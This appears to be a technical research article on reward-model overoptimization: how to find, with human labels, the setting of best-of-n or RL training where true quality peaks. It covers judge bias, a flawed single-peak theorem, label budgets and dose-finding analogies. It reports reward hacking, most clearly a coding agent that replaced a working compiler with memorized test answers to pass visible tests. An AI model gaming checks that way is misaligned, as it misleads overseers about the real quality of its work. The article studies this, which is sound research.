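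Some methods aim only to pick the best system, without measuring each one precisely. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) chooses the prompts that best separate the competing models. Across 23 datasets, this method needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. The largest saving was on summaries scored by word overlap, which has no rater noise, so the savings with human preferences could be much smaller.

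### When the judge shares the proxy's blind spots

The main danger in relying on a judge is that its error may grow with optimization, as the proxy's does. Khalaf and colleagues compare the proxy's growing error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Selecting responses that the proxy overrates affects the judge only if its errors are related to the proxy's. If both sets of errors follow a joint normal distribution, each extra point of proxy error in the selected responses brings on average

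β = Cov(judge error, proxy error) / Var(proxy error)

points of judge error. If the errors are unrelated, β is zero and the judge's error does not grow. But if both models reward length for its own sake, stronger optimization will produce longer answers that both overrate. A judge trained on different data from the proxy should have a lower β, though both may have learned the same biases from people.

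In the extreme case, the judge is also the target of optimization. Chaganty and colleagues describe summarization systems that developers tuned on ROUGE, a word-overlap score, until it could no longer distinguish them from human writers, even though human ratings of the systems had hardly improved.

In the running example, suppose the judge's error grows in proportion to KL, so that its curve is 0.2d − 0.05d² instead of 0.2d − 0.0667d².

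| n | Human win rate | Judge's win rate | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 62.8% | 1.1 points |
| 25 | 65.0% | 68.8% | 3.8 points |
| 147 | 63.3% | 70.0% | 6.7 points |
| 1,024 | 59.2% | 69.1% | 9.9 points |

The judge's curve peaks at n = 147 instead of n = 25. A developer who trusted it would lose only 1.7 points but would generate almost six times as many responses as necessary. Someone studying the location of the peak would get the wrong answer. The judge also places n = 1,024 more than 6 points above n = 4, although people prefer n = 4.

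Collecting more ratings from a biased judge narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. In translation tests by Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. A judge can mislead even when it agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with graded ratings, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect.

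### Why one human sample is not enough

Suppose the developer collects human labels only at n = 4, where generating responses takes little compute. The labels show that the judge's scores are 1.1 points too high there, so the developer subtracts 1.1 points from the whole curve. This lowers the curve but leaves its peak at n = 147, however many labels the developer collects at n = 4.

A more elaborate correction has the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge using its accuracy on a human-labeled calibration set. If the developer estimates that accuracy at n = 4 and applies it at every n, the correction shifts and stretches the curve vertically, so the peak stays at the same n.

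Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that the labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution, but responses selected at n = 4 and n = 147 come from different ones. For best-of-n, the developer could reweight the labels from n = 4 by proxy percentile to estimate the error at n = 147, but this would take about 19 times as many labels as collecting them at n = 147. For reinforcement learning, reweighting usually fails.

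### Human samples beyond the judge's peak

The solution is to measure the judge's error at several settings, including one beyond its peak. At n = 1 the error is zero on average if the responses are in random order. A sample at a large n then shows how much the error has grown.

With 400 labels at n = 1,024 and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so an error of 9.9 points is obvious. If the developer assumes that the error grows with d², subtracting it from the judge's curve puts the peak at d = 1.50, the correct location. Assuming growth with d or d³ instead puts the peak at 1.59 or 1.52, respectively. All three estimates are much closer to the correct location than the judge's own estimate of 2.00. Under the correct assumption, the 95% interval for the peak runs from about n = 15 to n = 42.

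This precision depends on the judge's error being smooth. The error might instead appear suddenly, for example when the model starts exploiting the proxy in a new way, so the developer should also collect labels near the judge's peak and below it. If the error grows with d², it should be about 6.7 points at n = 147. If 400 labels there show almost no error, the assumed shape is wrong, and the developer should sample more settings in between before trusting the corrected curve.

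A sample at large n also reveals the opposite mistake, where the judge's curve peaks too early. This happens if the judge becomes less accurate as optimization increases, without favoring either response, because its win rates then shrink toward 50%. Human win rates beyond the judge's peak would then be higher than the judge's. If the judge's curve never turns down, the far sample should come from the largest setting the developer's budget allows.

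Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels in every condition, chosen at random and kept separate from any examples used to tune the judge. Thirty labels are enough to apply the correction, but the margin of error on a win rate is still about 18 percentage points, so finding a peak takes hundreds of labels. Raters should see the same prompts at every setting. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of corrected comparisons by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

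A team has to repeat the human sampling when the reward model changes, because a new proxy may have different blind spots. Schultzberg warns that a team that collects human outcomes only where the judge is uncertain will not notice if the judge's confident decisions become unreliable. To catch this, the team can keep checking a random share of those decisions, which in a search for the peak means collecting some human labels at settings the judge has already ruled out.

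## Whether human-rated curves have one peak and follow the law

Fitting a law to find the peak requires the right formula for the curve, golden-section search requires a single peak, and fitting a local parabola requires a rounded top. Sharing labels across best-of-n settings requires none of these. Most of the evidence for the laws comes from models used in place of human raters.

Human ratings confirm that heavy optimization can lower real quality, but the published curves are too imprecise to show whether there is exactly one peak or which formula fits. Some best-of-n curves have two turning points. A theorem published in 2025 appears to guarantee at most one, but its proof contains an error.

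### Curves from human raters

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, using different KL penalties. Raters compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. One model had a KL of 250, or a distance of about 16.

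This is good evidence that the curve rises and then falls, but it locates the peak only roughly. The error bars show one standard error, so a 95% interval is about twice as long. If the bars of two settings just touch, the settings differ by only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, which could easily be chance.

Stiennon and colleagues also traced best-of-n curves up to n = 2,048, using three reward models and ROUGE, the word-overlap score. Under ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than under any of the reward models, and it declined much faster with further optimization. The reward models' curves are therefore flatter at large n, so their peaks are harder to locate.

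The curve for OpenAI's 2021 web-browsing model is shorter, ending at n = 64. Raters preferred its best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time. A curve this short gives little evidence of whether the win rate declines later. Even in the running example, which peaks at n = 25, the win rate at n = 64 is only half a point below the peak.

AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that simulates human feedback, found that with human raters, win rates rose and then fell as optimization increased. Simulated raters that disagreed with one another reproduced this pattern, but a single, more consistent GPT-4 rater did not. A curve measured with a consistent model judge may therefore show no peak even if human ratings would show one.

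None of these experiments tested the laws on human labels, and Aouad and colleagues left human preferences to future work. The researchers who developed the adaptive methods described so far also did not use them with human raters to locate an overoptimization peak.

### What a few thousand labels can show

Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons, some of which could form a human-rated best-of-n curve. They collected these labels to train their next reward model, so the number of labels varies widely between settings. The table shows how many labels compare each setting with human-written summaries, for one starting model and one reward model. The last column gives the running example's win rates for scale.

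| n | Labels | 95% margin | Win rate in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,335 | 2.7 points | 50.0% |
| 8 | 393 | 4.9 points | 63.9% |
| 64 | 52 | 13.6 points | 64.5% |
| 128 | 602 | 4.0 points | 63.6% |
| 256 | 307 | 5.6 points | 62.3% |
| 512 | 52 | 13.6 points | 60.8% |

From n = 8 to n = 512, the running example's win rates vary by 3.7 points, which is less than the margin of error at any of those settings. The data also include 582 direct comparisons between n = 128 and n = 256. These have a margin of error of about 4 points, while the running example's win rates at those two settings differ by 1.2 points.

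Fitting the best-of-n law to all six settings would help, but the developer would have to estimate the win rate at n = 1 as a third coefficient. It is not fixed at 50%, because the raters compared each summary with a human-written one. If the gains over n = 1 matched the running example exactly, Fieller's method would give a 95% interval for the peak from about n = 12 to n = 11,000. Even if the law were correct, these 2,741 labels could show that the curve bends, but they could not usefully locate the peak.

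Labels from a single checkpoint can show which side of the peak that checkpoint is on. If training with a KL penalty reaches its ideal result, true reward keeps rising as long as it is positively correlated with the proxy reward among the current model's own responses. Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare pairs of summaries from their final 6.7-billion-parameter model, at a KL of 14. The reward model agreed with the raters 62% of the time, with a standard error of about 2 points. This suggests that quality was still rising, so a KL of 14 was probably below the peak for that reward model. The inference is indirect because real training may not follow the ideal path, and simple agreement ignores how far apart the proxy scores are.

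Human raters, unlike gold models, can change their standards over a long project. This is a problem for an adaptive design because it labels different settings at different times. If raters become less tolerant of long answers, the settings in later batches will look worse even if they are not. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by repeating a comparison between the supervised model and the human-written summaries in most batches, and the result stayed roughly constant. A developer using an adaptive design should also repeat one comparison across batches.

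### A theorem about turning points

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n increases or has exactly one turning point, which can be a peak or a minimum. If this holds, a developer would not need precise human curves to justify searching for a single peak.

The following case contradicts it. Suppose that true reward is 1 for responses below the 50th proxy percentile and for those between the 99th and 99.99th, and 0 for all others. The best of n responses falls below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so the expected true reward is

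V(n) = 0.5ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 463 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 |

True reward falls until n is about 6, rises until n is about 463, and then falls again. The curve has two turning points even though true reward is bounded and never negative, as the theorem requires.

### Where the proof fails

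The proof considers the slope of the curve, which is

V′(n) = ∫ r(u)·(1/n + log u)·n·u^(n−1) du,

where r(u) is again the average true reward at percentile u. It then has four steps:

1. The factor 1/n + log u is negative below the percentile exp(−1/n) and positive above it.
2. Since r(u) is never negative, the product r(u)(1/n + log u) also changes sign at most once, from negative to positive.
3. By a theorem of the mathematician Samuel Karlin, averaging a function over the best-of-n distributions cannot create extra sign changes. As n varies, the average changes sign at most as often as the function does as u varies.
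4. The slope therefore changes sign at most once, so the curve has at most one turning point.

The error is in step 3. Karlin's theorem applies to a fixed function of u, but the product r(u)(1/n + log u) changes with n, so its average could be zero for several values of n.

This happens twice in the counterexample. Near n = 6, the factor changes sign at about the 85th percentile, and the good responses in the bottom half balance those above the 99th percentile. At n = 463, the factor changes sign at the 99.78th percentile, inside the upper group of good responses, and the responses in that group below this percentile balance those above it.

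Karlin's theorem also preserves the order of the signs. If step 3 were valid, the slope could change only from negative to positive, so a best-of-n curve could have a minimum but never a peak. That would rule out overoptimization, including the peak at n ≈ 12.5 in Khalaf and colleagues' own toy problem.

### A condition that guarantees one peak

The argument works if true reward rises and then falls with the proxy percentile. Choose any level c and consider r(u) − c, which does not depend on n. If r(u) rises and then falls, this difference can at most go from negative to positive and back to negative. Karlin's theorem then applies to

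V(n) − c = ∫ (r(u) − c)·n·u^(n−1) du,

so V(n) can cross the level c at most twice, first going up and then coming down. Since this is true for every level, the curve cannot have two peaks. (The original theorem assumes a property of the distributions that handles only one sign change. Best-of-n has a stronger version that handles any number.)

The condition is plausible when a reward model is accurate for ordinary responses and makes its worst mistakes on the highest-scoring ones. It fails if the reward model has one flaw that affects moderately high scores and another that affects extreme ones. A developer can test it by labeling responses in percentile bands. With 1,000 labels in each band, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two bands is 4.4 percentage points, so a large dip in the middle would be visible.

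Averaging the curves of prompts that peak at different settings can produce a curve with more than one peak. This would not happen if each prompt followed the best-of-n law with its own coefficients. The law is a parabola in the distance d, and every prompt has the same d at a given n, so the average curve would also be a parabola and would follow the law.

The peak might also lie below n = 1, where no developer can use it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, provides an example with only five possible outputs, which makes every expected reward exact:

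| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs. Under best-of-n, true reward rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls toward 0.10 as output e is selected more often. Proxy B gives its highest score to output a, which is worthless and already makes up half of all responses. With proxy B, true reward falls to 0.18 at n = 2 and keeps falling. Under both proxies, true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, so the condition holds. But the formula's peak for proxy B is at n of about 0.5, and n can't go below 1, so the developer sees only the decline.

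### Shapes that depend on the method

Wahi also compared best-of-n with two other ways of optimizing the same proxies. One reweights the outputs exponentially, as ideal training with a KL penalty would. The other, a stand-in for changing the prompt, can shift probability in only one direction and by a limited amount.

Under proxy A, exponential reweighting peaked at about 0.67, then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The restricted method ended at 0.60 because its limit kept it from concentrating on output e. The same limit did not help under proxy B, where the method ended at 0.04. Raters may therefore find a peak for one method and not for another, even with the same starting model and proxy.

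Stiennon and colleagues report that when best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average proxy reward, raters judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further in KL. If this is generally true, a developer could use the proxy reward at a best-of-n peak, instead of its KL, to choose the first reinforcement learning checkpoints to test.

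Coding agents can also overoptimize as they search for better programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. The agents revised their programs repeatedly, using one of three search strategies to decide which version to build on. Nearly all the agents passed most visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates depended on the agent and the strategy. The typical gap grew late in the search for two strategies and stayed flatter for the third, which always kept the version with the best visible score.

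The gap between visible and hidden pass rates can grow while a program improves, for example when the visible rate rises by 10 points and the hidden one by 5, so a growing gap does not show that quality has peaked. In one case, though, quality clearly fell. An agent writing a C compiler first produced a genuine one that passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of hidden ones. The search later replaced it with a lookup table of memorized answers, which passed 97% of visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Neither a smooth law nor a local parabola can describe this sudden drop.

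### Best-of-n without a peak in n

Another option is to change the method so that quality does not decline at large N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyzes a simple variant in which the developer draws N responses, keeps the top 1/M by proxy reward, and returns one of these at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 25, the user sees a random response from the top 40.

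Let ε be the probability that the reward model wrongly ranks two random responses from the starting model. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as it was under the starting model, so it can amplify the reward model's errors by up to a factor of N. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss in win rate therefore includes a term that grows with N·ε. In the bound for the variant, the corresponding term is M·ε, and the only term that depends on N is 1/N. This term shrinks as N grows, so the developer can generate more responses without weakening the guarantee.

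The guarantee applies to an upper bound, so the actual win rate can still fall as N increases. When N is at most M, the variant keeps only one response and is identical to best-of-N. With M = 1,000, the running example would still peak at N = 25 and decline until N reached 1,000. The peak disappears only if M is small enough, so the developer has to find the best M instead of the best n.

That may be an easier search. For large N, the average true reward W(M) is the average of r(u) over the top 1/M of responses, and its slope is

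W′(M) = ( W(M) − r(1 − 1/M) )/M.

The developer should increase M as long as responses above the cutoff are better on average than responses right at the cutoff. Raters can judge both groups, and labels on responses at different percentiles can be reused for every value of M.

The variant can also have a higher peak. In Khalaf and colleagues' toy problem, where true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the best M is about 7.5, and it gives an average true reward 18% higher than best-of-n can achieve. Best-of-n does worse because it tends to pick from the very top of the ranking, where true reward falls to zero. Sriraman and Block still expect best-of-n to remain more common, because its guarantee with a well-chosen n is nearly as strong.

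### If the curve levels off

There is a theoretical reason to expect some curves to level off without falling. In one of Aouad and colleagues' proofs, the proxy reward of a response is its expected true reward given all the comparisons in the training data. For any policy based on those comparisons, average true reward then equals average proxy reward, so true reward cannot fall while proxy reward rises. True reward can still rise only so far, because the comparisons contain limited information. Real reward models are not calibrated this well, but with a better-calibrated one, the curve could level off instead of falling.

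Quality can also stay flat while a proxy improves greatly. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a model judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had only adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

Suppose the win rate in the running example rises to 65% at n = 25 as before and then stays there. Fitting the best-of-n law to exact win rates at n = 10 and n = 1,024 gives a peak at n = 87. If the developer replaces n = 1,024 with n = 22,000, the estimated peak moves to about n = 260. The law includes a decline, so the fitted peak always falls somewhere between the rise and the farthest setting. If the estimate moves when the farthest setting changes, that is a sign that the law is wrong.

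A local parabola fails in a similar way. If the middle and upper settings are both on the plateau and the lower one is not, the formula moves the estimate up by exactly h/2, where h is the half-width of the window, however far the lower setting's score is below the plateau. Each new round moves the window further along the plateau until all three settings are tied.

Search methods don't assume a formula for the curve, so a wrong formula can't bias their results. They do need a tolerance, because they may otherwise fail to stop when settings are tied. If the curve is flat, labels shared across best-of-n settings would show that.

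None of these mistakes reduces true reward as long as the chosen setting is on the plateau, but the developer wastes computation by generating 87 or 260 responses per prompt when 25 would do. The mistakes matter more to a researcher studying the peak's location, who would report a peak that does not exist. A basic check for a plateau needs only about 280 direct comparisons between n = 25 and n = 1,024, which give a margin of error equal to the 5.8-point decline in the original running example.

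### If the curve has two peaks

A second peak can be much more costly. Consider a reward model with two separate flaws, so that the chance of beating the starting model depends on the proxy percentile as follows:

| Proxy percentile | Chance of beating the starting model |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 42% |
| 50 to 90 | 60% |
| 90 to 99 | 48% |
| 99 to 99.99 | 68% |
| Above 99.99 | 20% |

The best-of-n win rate rises to 55.5% at n = 4, dips to 53.0% at n = 20, and climbs to a higher peak of 65.8% at n = 375. By n = 10,000, it has fallen to 38%.

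Golden-section search from n = 1 to n = 256 begins by comparing n = 4 with n = 14. The win rate is 2.2 points higher at n = 4, so even with perfect measurements the search discards everything above n = 14. It ends near n = 4, where the win rate is about 10 points below its maximum. A search that starts from n = 1 and compares neighboring settings directly would also stop near n = 4 if it took small steps.

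A coarse grid reduces this risk. With grid points at n = 4, 10, 25, 68 and 256, the win rates are 55.5%, 54.0%, 53.2%, 57.6% and 65.3%, so the developer can see that the best region is at large n and fit a parabola there. UniTT, a bandit method that assumes a single peak, can also reveal the problem, because once its confidence intervals are narrow enough, no single-peaked curve passes through all of them. The developer should then switch to a method that does not assume a single peak.

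Fitting the best-of-n law to exact win rates at n = 10 and n = 1,024 gives a curve that bends upward and has no peak, so the developer can at least tell that something is wrong. Fitting it to two settings on either side of the second peak could give a plausible answer with no sign of a problem.

A model judge can reveal both peaks if its errors are small and change smoothly. But a dip of 2.5 points is smaller than many judges' errors, so confirming it would require human labels.

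Sharing labels across best-of-n settings handles this case best because it recovers the whole curve, however many peaks there are. The dip from 60% to 48% between neighboring bands is also easier to detect than the much smaller dip it causes in the curve. The method still needs enough labels near the top of the ranking. A developer with few labels above the 99th percentile could miss the second peak, and one with none above the 99.99th would not see the decline after it.

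## How many labels each approach needs

The published human ratings do not show whether the curve has one peak or follows a law, so a developer has to decide how much to assume. Stronger assumptions reduce the number of labels needed. In the running example, fitting the best-of-n law locates the peak to within 20% of its true distance with about 520 labels, while a search that assumes only a single peak needs about 150,000.

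The gap is much smaller for a developer who just wants a good setting to deploy. Dividing about 4,500 labels equally among five settings gives a 95% chance of choosing one that achieves at least 95% of the best possible gain. This approach doesn't assume that the curve follows a law or has a single peak.

### Locating the peak with a law

Suppose the target is a standard error of 10% of the peak's distance, which is 0.15 in the running example. The usual 95% interval then runs from d = 1.21 to d = 1.79, or from n = 11 to n = 67.

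With all m labels at d = 3, twice the peak's distance, the standard error is 1.25/√m. Reducing it to 0.15 takes (1.25/0.15)², or about 70, labels. To use this design, the developer must already know roughly how high the peak is and at what distance it occurs.

A developer without that knowledge can divide the labels equally among six settings, at d = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. These correspond to n of about 2, 6, 25, 147, 1,400 and 22,000. If S₂, S₃ and S₄ are the averages of d², d³ and d⁴ over the six settings, the variance of the estimated location is

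(S₄ − 4d\*S₃ + 4d\*²S₂) / ( 16β²m(S₂S₄ − S₃²) ).

The averages are 3.792, 9.188 and 23.698, which gives a variance of 6.97/m. Dividing 6.97 by 0.15² gives about 310 labels.

Both designs use n = 22,000, and few developers could generate that many samples for many prompts. Bartroff notes that practical limits often restrict experimenters to second-best designs. The next table shows the best design under the law for several limits on n, with each label on a new prompt.

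| Largest n available | Labels needed | Responses to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 70 | 1.5 million |
| 8,192 | 140 | 950,000 |
| 1,024 | 580 | 355,000 |
| 430 | 1,070 | 245,000 |

Most of the law's advantage comes from the largest settings, where the two laws Gao and colleagues fitted place the peak differently. With n limited to 430, the law needs about 1,070 labels, while a parabola fitted to three settings over nearly the same range needs about 1,700.

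### Locating the peak with a local slope

A local estimate compares two settings at equal distances h on either side of the suspected peak. Its standard error is 1/(2κh√m), where κ is the curvature (0.133 in the running example) and m is the number of labels. A standard error of 0.15 therefore requires m = (25/h)² labels.

| Points on either side of the peak | Settings | Labels for the slope | Labels to show that the curve bends |
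|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | n = 4 and 430 | 1,100 | 3,100 |
| 20% | n = 10 and 68 | 7,000 | 120,000 |
| 10% | n = 16 and 40 | 28,000 | 1.9 million |

The third column assumes that the developer already knows the curvature. The last column shows how many labels it takes to detect any curvature from within the window, with a third of the labels at the center and a third at each side. Curvature is much harder to detect than slope in a narrow window, so a developer who uses one has to get the curvature from the earlier, coarser batch.

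Uncertain curvature also makes the standard errors misleading, because the estimate can be far from the true peak when chance makes the curve look too straight. With 310 labels on six settings, the law's estimate falls within 20% of the true distance about 90% of the time, not the 95% that the standard errors imply. Reaching 95% takes about 520 labels.

The parabola is affected more. With 1,700 labels in three equal groups at d = 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25, its estimate is within 20% of the true distance only about 80% of the time. In about 7% of cases, the fitted parabola bends upward and has no peak. Raising the 80% to 95% takes about 4,500 labels, even though the window is centered on the peak.

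### Proving that one setting is better

Proving which of two settings is better takes far more labels. The true win rates at n = 16 and n = 32 differ by 0.098 percentage points. If the developer splits N labels evenly between the two settings, using each label to compare a setting with the starting model, the estimated difference in win rates has a standard error of 1/√N. The 95% margin of error equals the true difference when N = (1.96/0.00098)², or about 4 million.

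Direct comparison divides that number by four, and nested candidate sets divide it by four again.

| Method | Labels | Cost at $1.30 a label |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates over the starting model | 4 million | $5.2 million |
| Direct comparison, separate candidates | 1 million | $1.3 million |
| Direct comparison, nested candidates | 250,000 | $325,000 |
| Labels shared by proxy percentile | 250,000 | $325,000 |

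The last two methods tie because n = 32 is twice n = 16. With margins this wide, the study would reach a clear result only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes twice as many labels in every row. The difference at stake is less than 1% of the gain, so hardly any developer would find this worthwhile.

A search that assumes only a single peak also depends on comparisons of this kind, though it can use wider spacing. If the developer shows that n = 25 beats both n = 10 and n = 68, the peak must lie between those two, which is almost exactly the range within 20% of the true distance. By the lower bound that Poiani and colleagues proved, showing this takes about 150,000 labels with separate win rates, 56,000 with direct comparisons, and 22,000 with nested ones.

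### Shared labels and model judges

Sharing labels across all best-of-n settings avoids these pairwise tests. With m labels, the standard error of the estimated peak is 8.6/√m if the developer chooses the right percentiles to label, so about 3,300 labels reach the 0.15 target. But choosing those percentiles requires knowing the peak. If the developer instead divides the labels equally among ten percentile bands, reaching the target takes about 6,000 labels, and a 95% chance of landing within 20% of the true peak takes about 6,300.

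If the developer instead labels randomly chosen responses, the kind of input Khalaf and colleagues use, they need about 39,000 labels to reach the 0.15 target.

A model judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to about 120, all at n = 1,024. This assumes unlimited judge ratings, a correlation of 0.5 between those ratings and human labels, and an error that grows with d². Checking the last assumption with 400 labels at each of three settings brings the total to 1,200.

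### Counting for loss

Under the best-of-n law, the share of the gain that a developer loses is the square of the relative error in distance:

loss / greatest gain = (d/d\* − 1)².

An error of 10% reduces the gain by 1%, or 0.15 percentage points in the running example. An error of 20% reduces it by 4%, or 0.6 points. The developer keeps at least 95% of the gain if the error is no more than √0.05, or 22%, in either direction, which allows any n from 10 to 78.

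This range spans a factor of almost 8, so a grid that multiplies n by 7 at each step cannot skip over it. The difficulty is recognizing which setting on the grid is good.

One design tests five settings, n = 4, 10, 25, 68 and 256. The middle three each keep at least 95% of the gain, while n = 4 and n = 256 are 3.3 and 2.7 points below the peak. With 900 labels per setting, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so there is about a 5% chance that n = 4 or n = 256 has the highest measured win rate. The design needs 4,500 labels in total, which cost about $5,900.

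This count is specific to the running example, while the 31,000 labels calculated earlier for a tolerance of 2 points provide a guarantee on any curve.

Even a poor search does fairly well on this grid. A developer who picked one of the five settings at random would lose 1.4 points on average. With 100 labels at each setting, the average loss falls to about 1 point, and with 900 to about half a point. Much of the benefit comes from choosing a sensible range to test, which a model judge may be able to suggest.

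Direct comparisons with nested candidates can need even fewer labels. Suppose the developer tests only n = 4, 25 and 256, and compares n = 25 with the other two. About 630 labels against n = 4 and 1,100 against n = 256 give a 95% chance that n = 25 wins both comparisons. But this grid happens to include the peak. With n = 7, 49 and 343, the comparison between n = 49 and n = 7 is much closer, and the total rises from about 1,700 labels to 6,600.

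Knowing the law still helps, but it reduces the number of labels by less than it does for locating the peak. With six settings, using the law takes about 460 labels for a 95% chance of keeping 95% of the gain. The local parabola takes about 4,200 and shared labels in ten bands take about 5,200, both close to the simple grid's 4,500.

The law becomes more valuable as the tolerance shrinks. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) proves that the best achievable loss falls as 1/T for quadratic curves, where T is the number of measurements. For smooth curves with a definite bend but no known formula, it falls only as 1/√T. Four times as many labels therefore cut the loss to a quarter in the first case and to a half in the second. (The N^(−2/3) rate given earlier lies between the two because it assumes a smoother curve.)

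If a developer tests settings on real users and counts the quality lost during the test, the faster rate no longer applies, and the average loss per measurement falls only as 1/√T, even for quadratics. Under the best-of-n law, the labels that best locate the peak come from settings far from it, where users would receive worse responses.

### When a small loss matters

All of these counts rely on the curve being flat on both sides of its peak. If quality falls steeply after the peak, stopping slightly too late can lose much of the gain. If the running example rose as before but declined ten times as fast, overshooting by 20% would lose 6 points, or 40% of the gain, while undershooting by 20% would still lose 4% of it.

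The developer should then aim below the estimated peak. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.15, stopping about 0.9 standard errors early, at n = 16 instead of n = 25, minimizes the average loss, halving it from 0.8 to 0.4 points. The margin should be larger when a sudden collapse is possible, as with the coding agent in *SpecBench* that replaced a working compiler with memorized answers.

Win rates barely reflect rare but severe harm. If stronger optimization makes one response in 1,000 dangerous, the win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the developer could find the peak precisely and still deploy an unsafe setting. Raters would have to read about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous response, so the developer needs a separate test aimed at the harm.

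### Evidence from early clinical trials

Cancer researchers face a similar search when they choose the dose of a new drug. Higher doses of traditional chemotherapy usually work better but cause more side effects, while the benefit of drugs that target specific molecules in cancer cells may peak at a middle dose. Researchers look for the optimal biological dose, roughly the most effective dose that is still safe, and they often have only a few dozen patients. For each patient, they record two yes-or-no results, whether the drug worked and whether it caused serious side effects.

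Zang, Lee and Yuan, in *Adaptive Designs for Identifying Optimal Biological Dose for Molecularly Targeted Agents*, compared three designs that closely match the approaches considered here:

- The logistic design fits a quadratic to the log-odds of benefit across all doses.
- The isotonic design assumes only a single peak. It tries every dose as the possible peak, averages neighboring results that break the rise-and-fall pattern, and keeps the peak that fits best.
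- The local logistic design looks at the slope between the current dose and the one below. It raises the dose if the probability of an upward slope is above 40%, and lowers it if the probability is below 30%. At the end, it picks a dose with the isotonic method.

They simulated 5,000 trials for each of several curves. Each trial had five doses and 30 patients, treated three at a time. The table shows how often each design chose the correct dose on the rise-and-fall curves.

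| True benefit at doses 1 to 5 | Correct dose | Logistic | Isotonic | Local logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 55% | 4 | 31.1% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| The same, with milder side effects | 4 | 36.4% | 52.7% | 62.8% |
| The same, but dose 4 is too toxic | 3 | 51.8% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 60%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 20% | 2 | 64.4% | 78.6% | 77.0% |

The logistic design did worst of the three where the curve rose steadily and then dropped sharply. Its quadratic is symmetric, so it fits such a curve poorly. When fitted to the true log-odds in the first row, the quadratic is only slightly higher at dose 4 than at dose 3, and with 30 patients, chance can easily reverse that order. In the simulations, the design chose dose 3 more often than dose 4.

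On a more rounded curve, with benefits of 40%, 60%, 80%, 70% and 55% and few side effects, the result reversed. The logistic design chose correctly 60.7% of the time and the local one 51.1%. Zang and colleagues nevertheless recommend against the logistic design because its performance depends so much on the shape of the curve. The design also performed worse as they added doses.

Mozgunov and Jaki (2018), in *An information-theoretic Phase I/II design for molecularly targeted agents*, reached a similar result with six doses and 60 patients. Their design estimates each dose separately, without fitting a curve, and assigns the next patients to the dose that looks closest to an ideal balance of benefit and safety. On four rise-and-fall curves, it chose the correct dose in 47% to 80% of 10,000 simulated trials. One model-based design ranged from 49% to 76%, and another from 20% to 96%. The second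 reached 96% because it tended to recommend the lowest dose, which was correct on one of the curves.

Other simulations favor model-based designs. *Joint TITE-CRM* covers trials in which some outcomes arrive late. Across 20 scenarios, two model-based designs chose correctly more often than a third model-based design and a simpler, rule-based one. The rule-based design was too cautious about raising the dose when every dose was very safe. *A Bayesian phase 2 model based adaptive design to optimise antivenom dosing* simulated trials of a snakebite treatment with up to 260 patients. The model-based design approached the best dose faster than a rule-based one in all seven scenarios, including three where its model was wrong.

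These four studies come from researchers who proposed new designs and also chose the test curves, so the rankings deserve some caution. Still, Zang and colleagues' results suggest that a model helps when the real curve resembles it but can hurt performance considerably otherwise.

*Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared seven existing designs that rely mostly on simple decision rules. With four doses and at most 30 patients, the designs chose the correct dose in 68% to 74% of simulated trials on single-peaked curves. The best design, STEIN, fits a single-peaked curve for each possible peak and averages the curves, weighting each by how well it matches the data.

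The designs were much worse at recognizing that no dose was acceptable. In trials with single-peaked benefit but no dose that was both safe and effective enough, they rejected every dose only 31% to 50% of the time, with STEIN the lowest. A developer faces the same risk when every amount of optimization makes responses worse, so the search should include n = 1 as an option.

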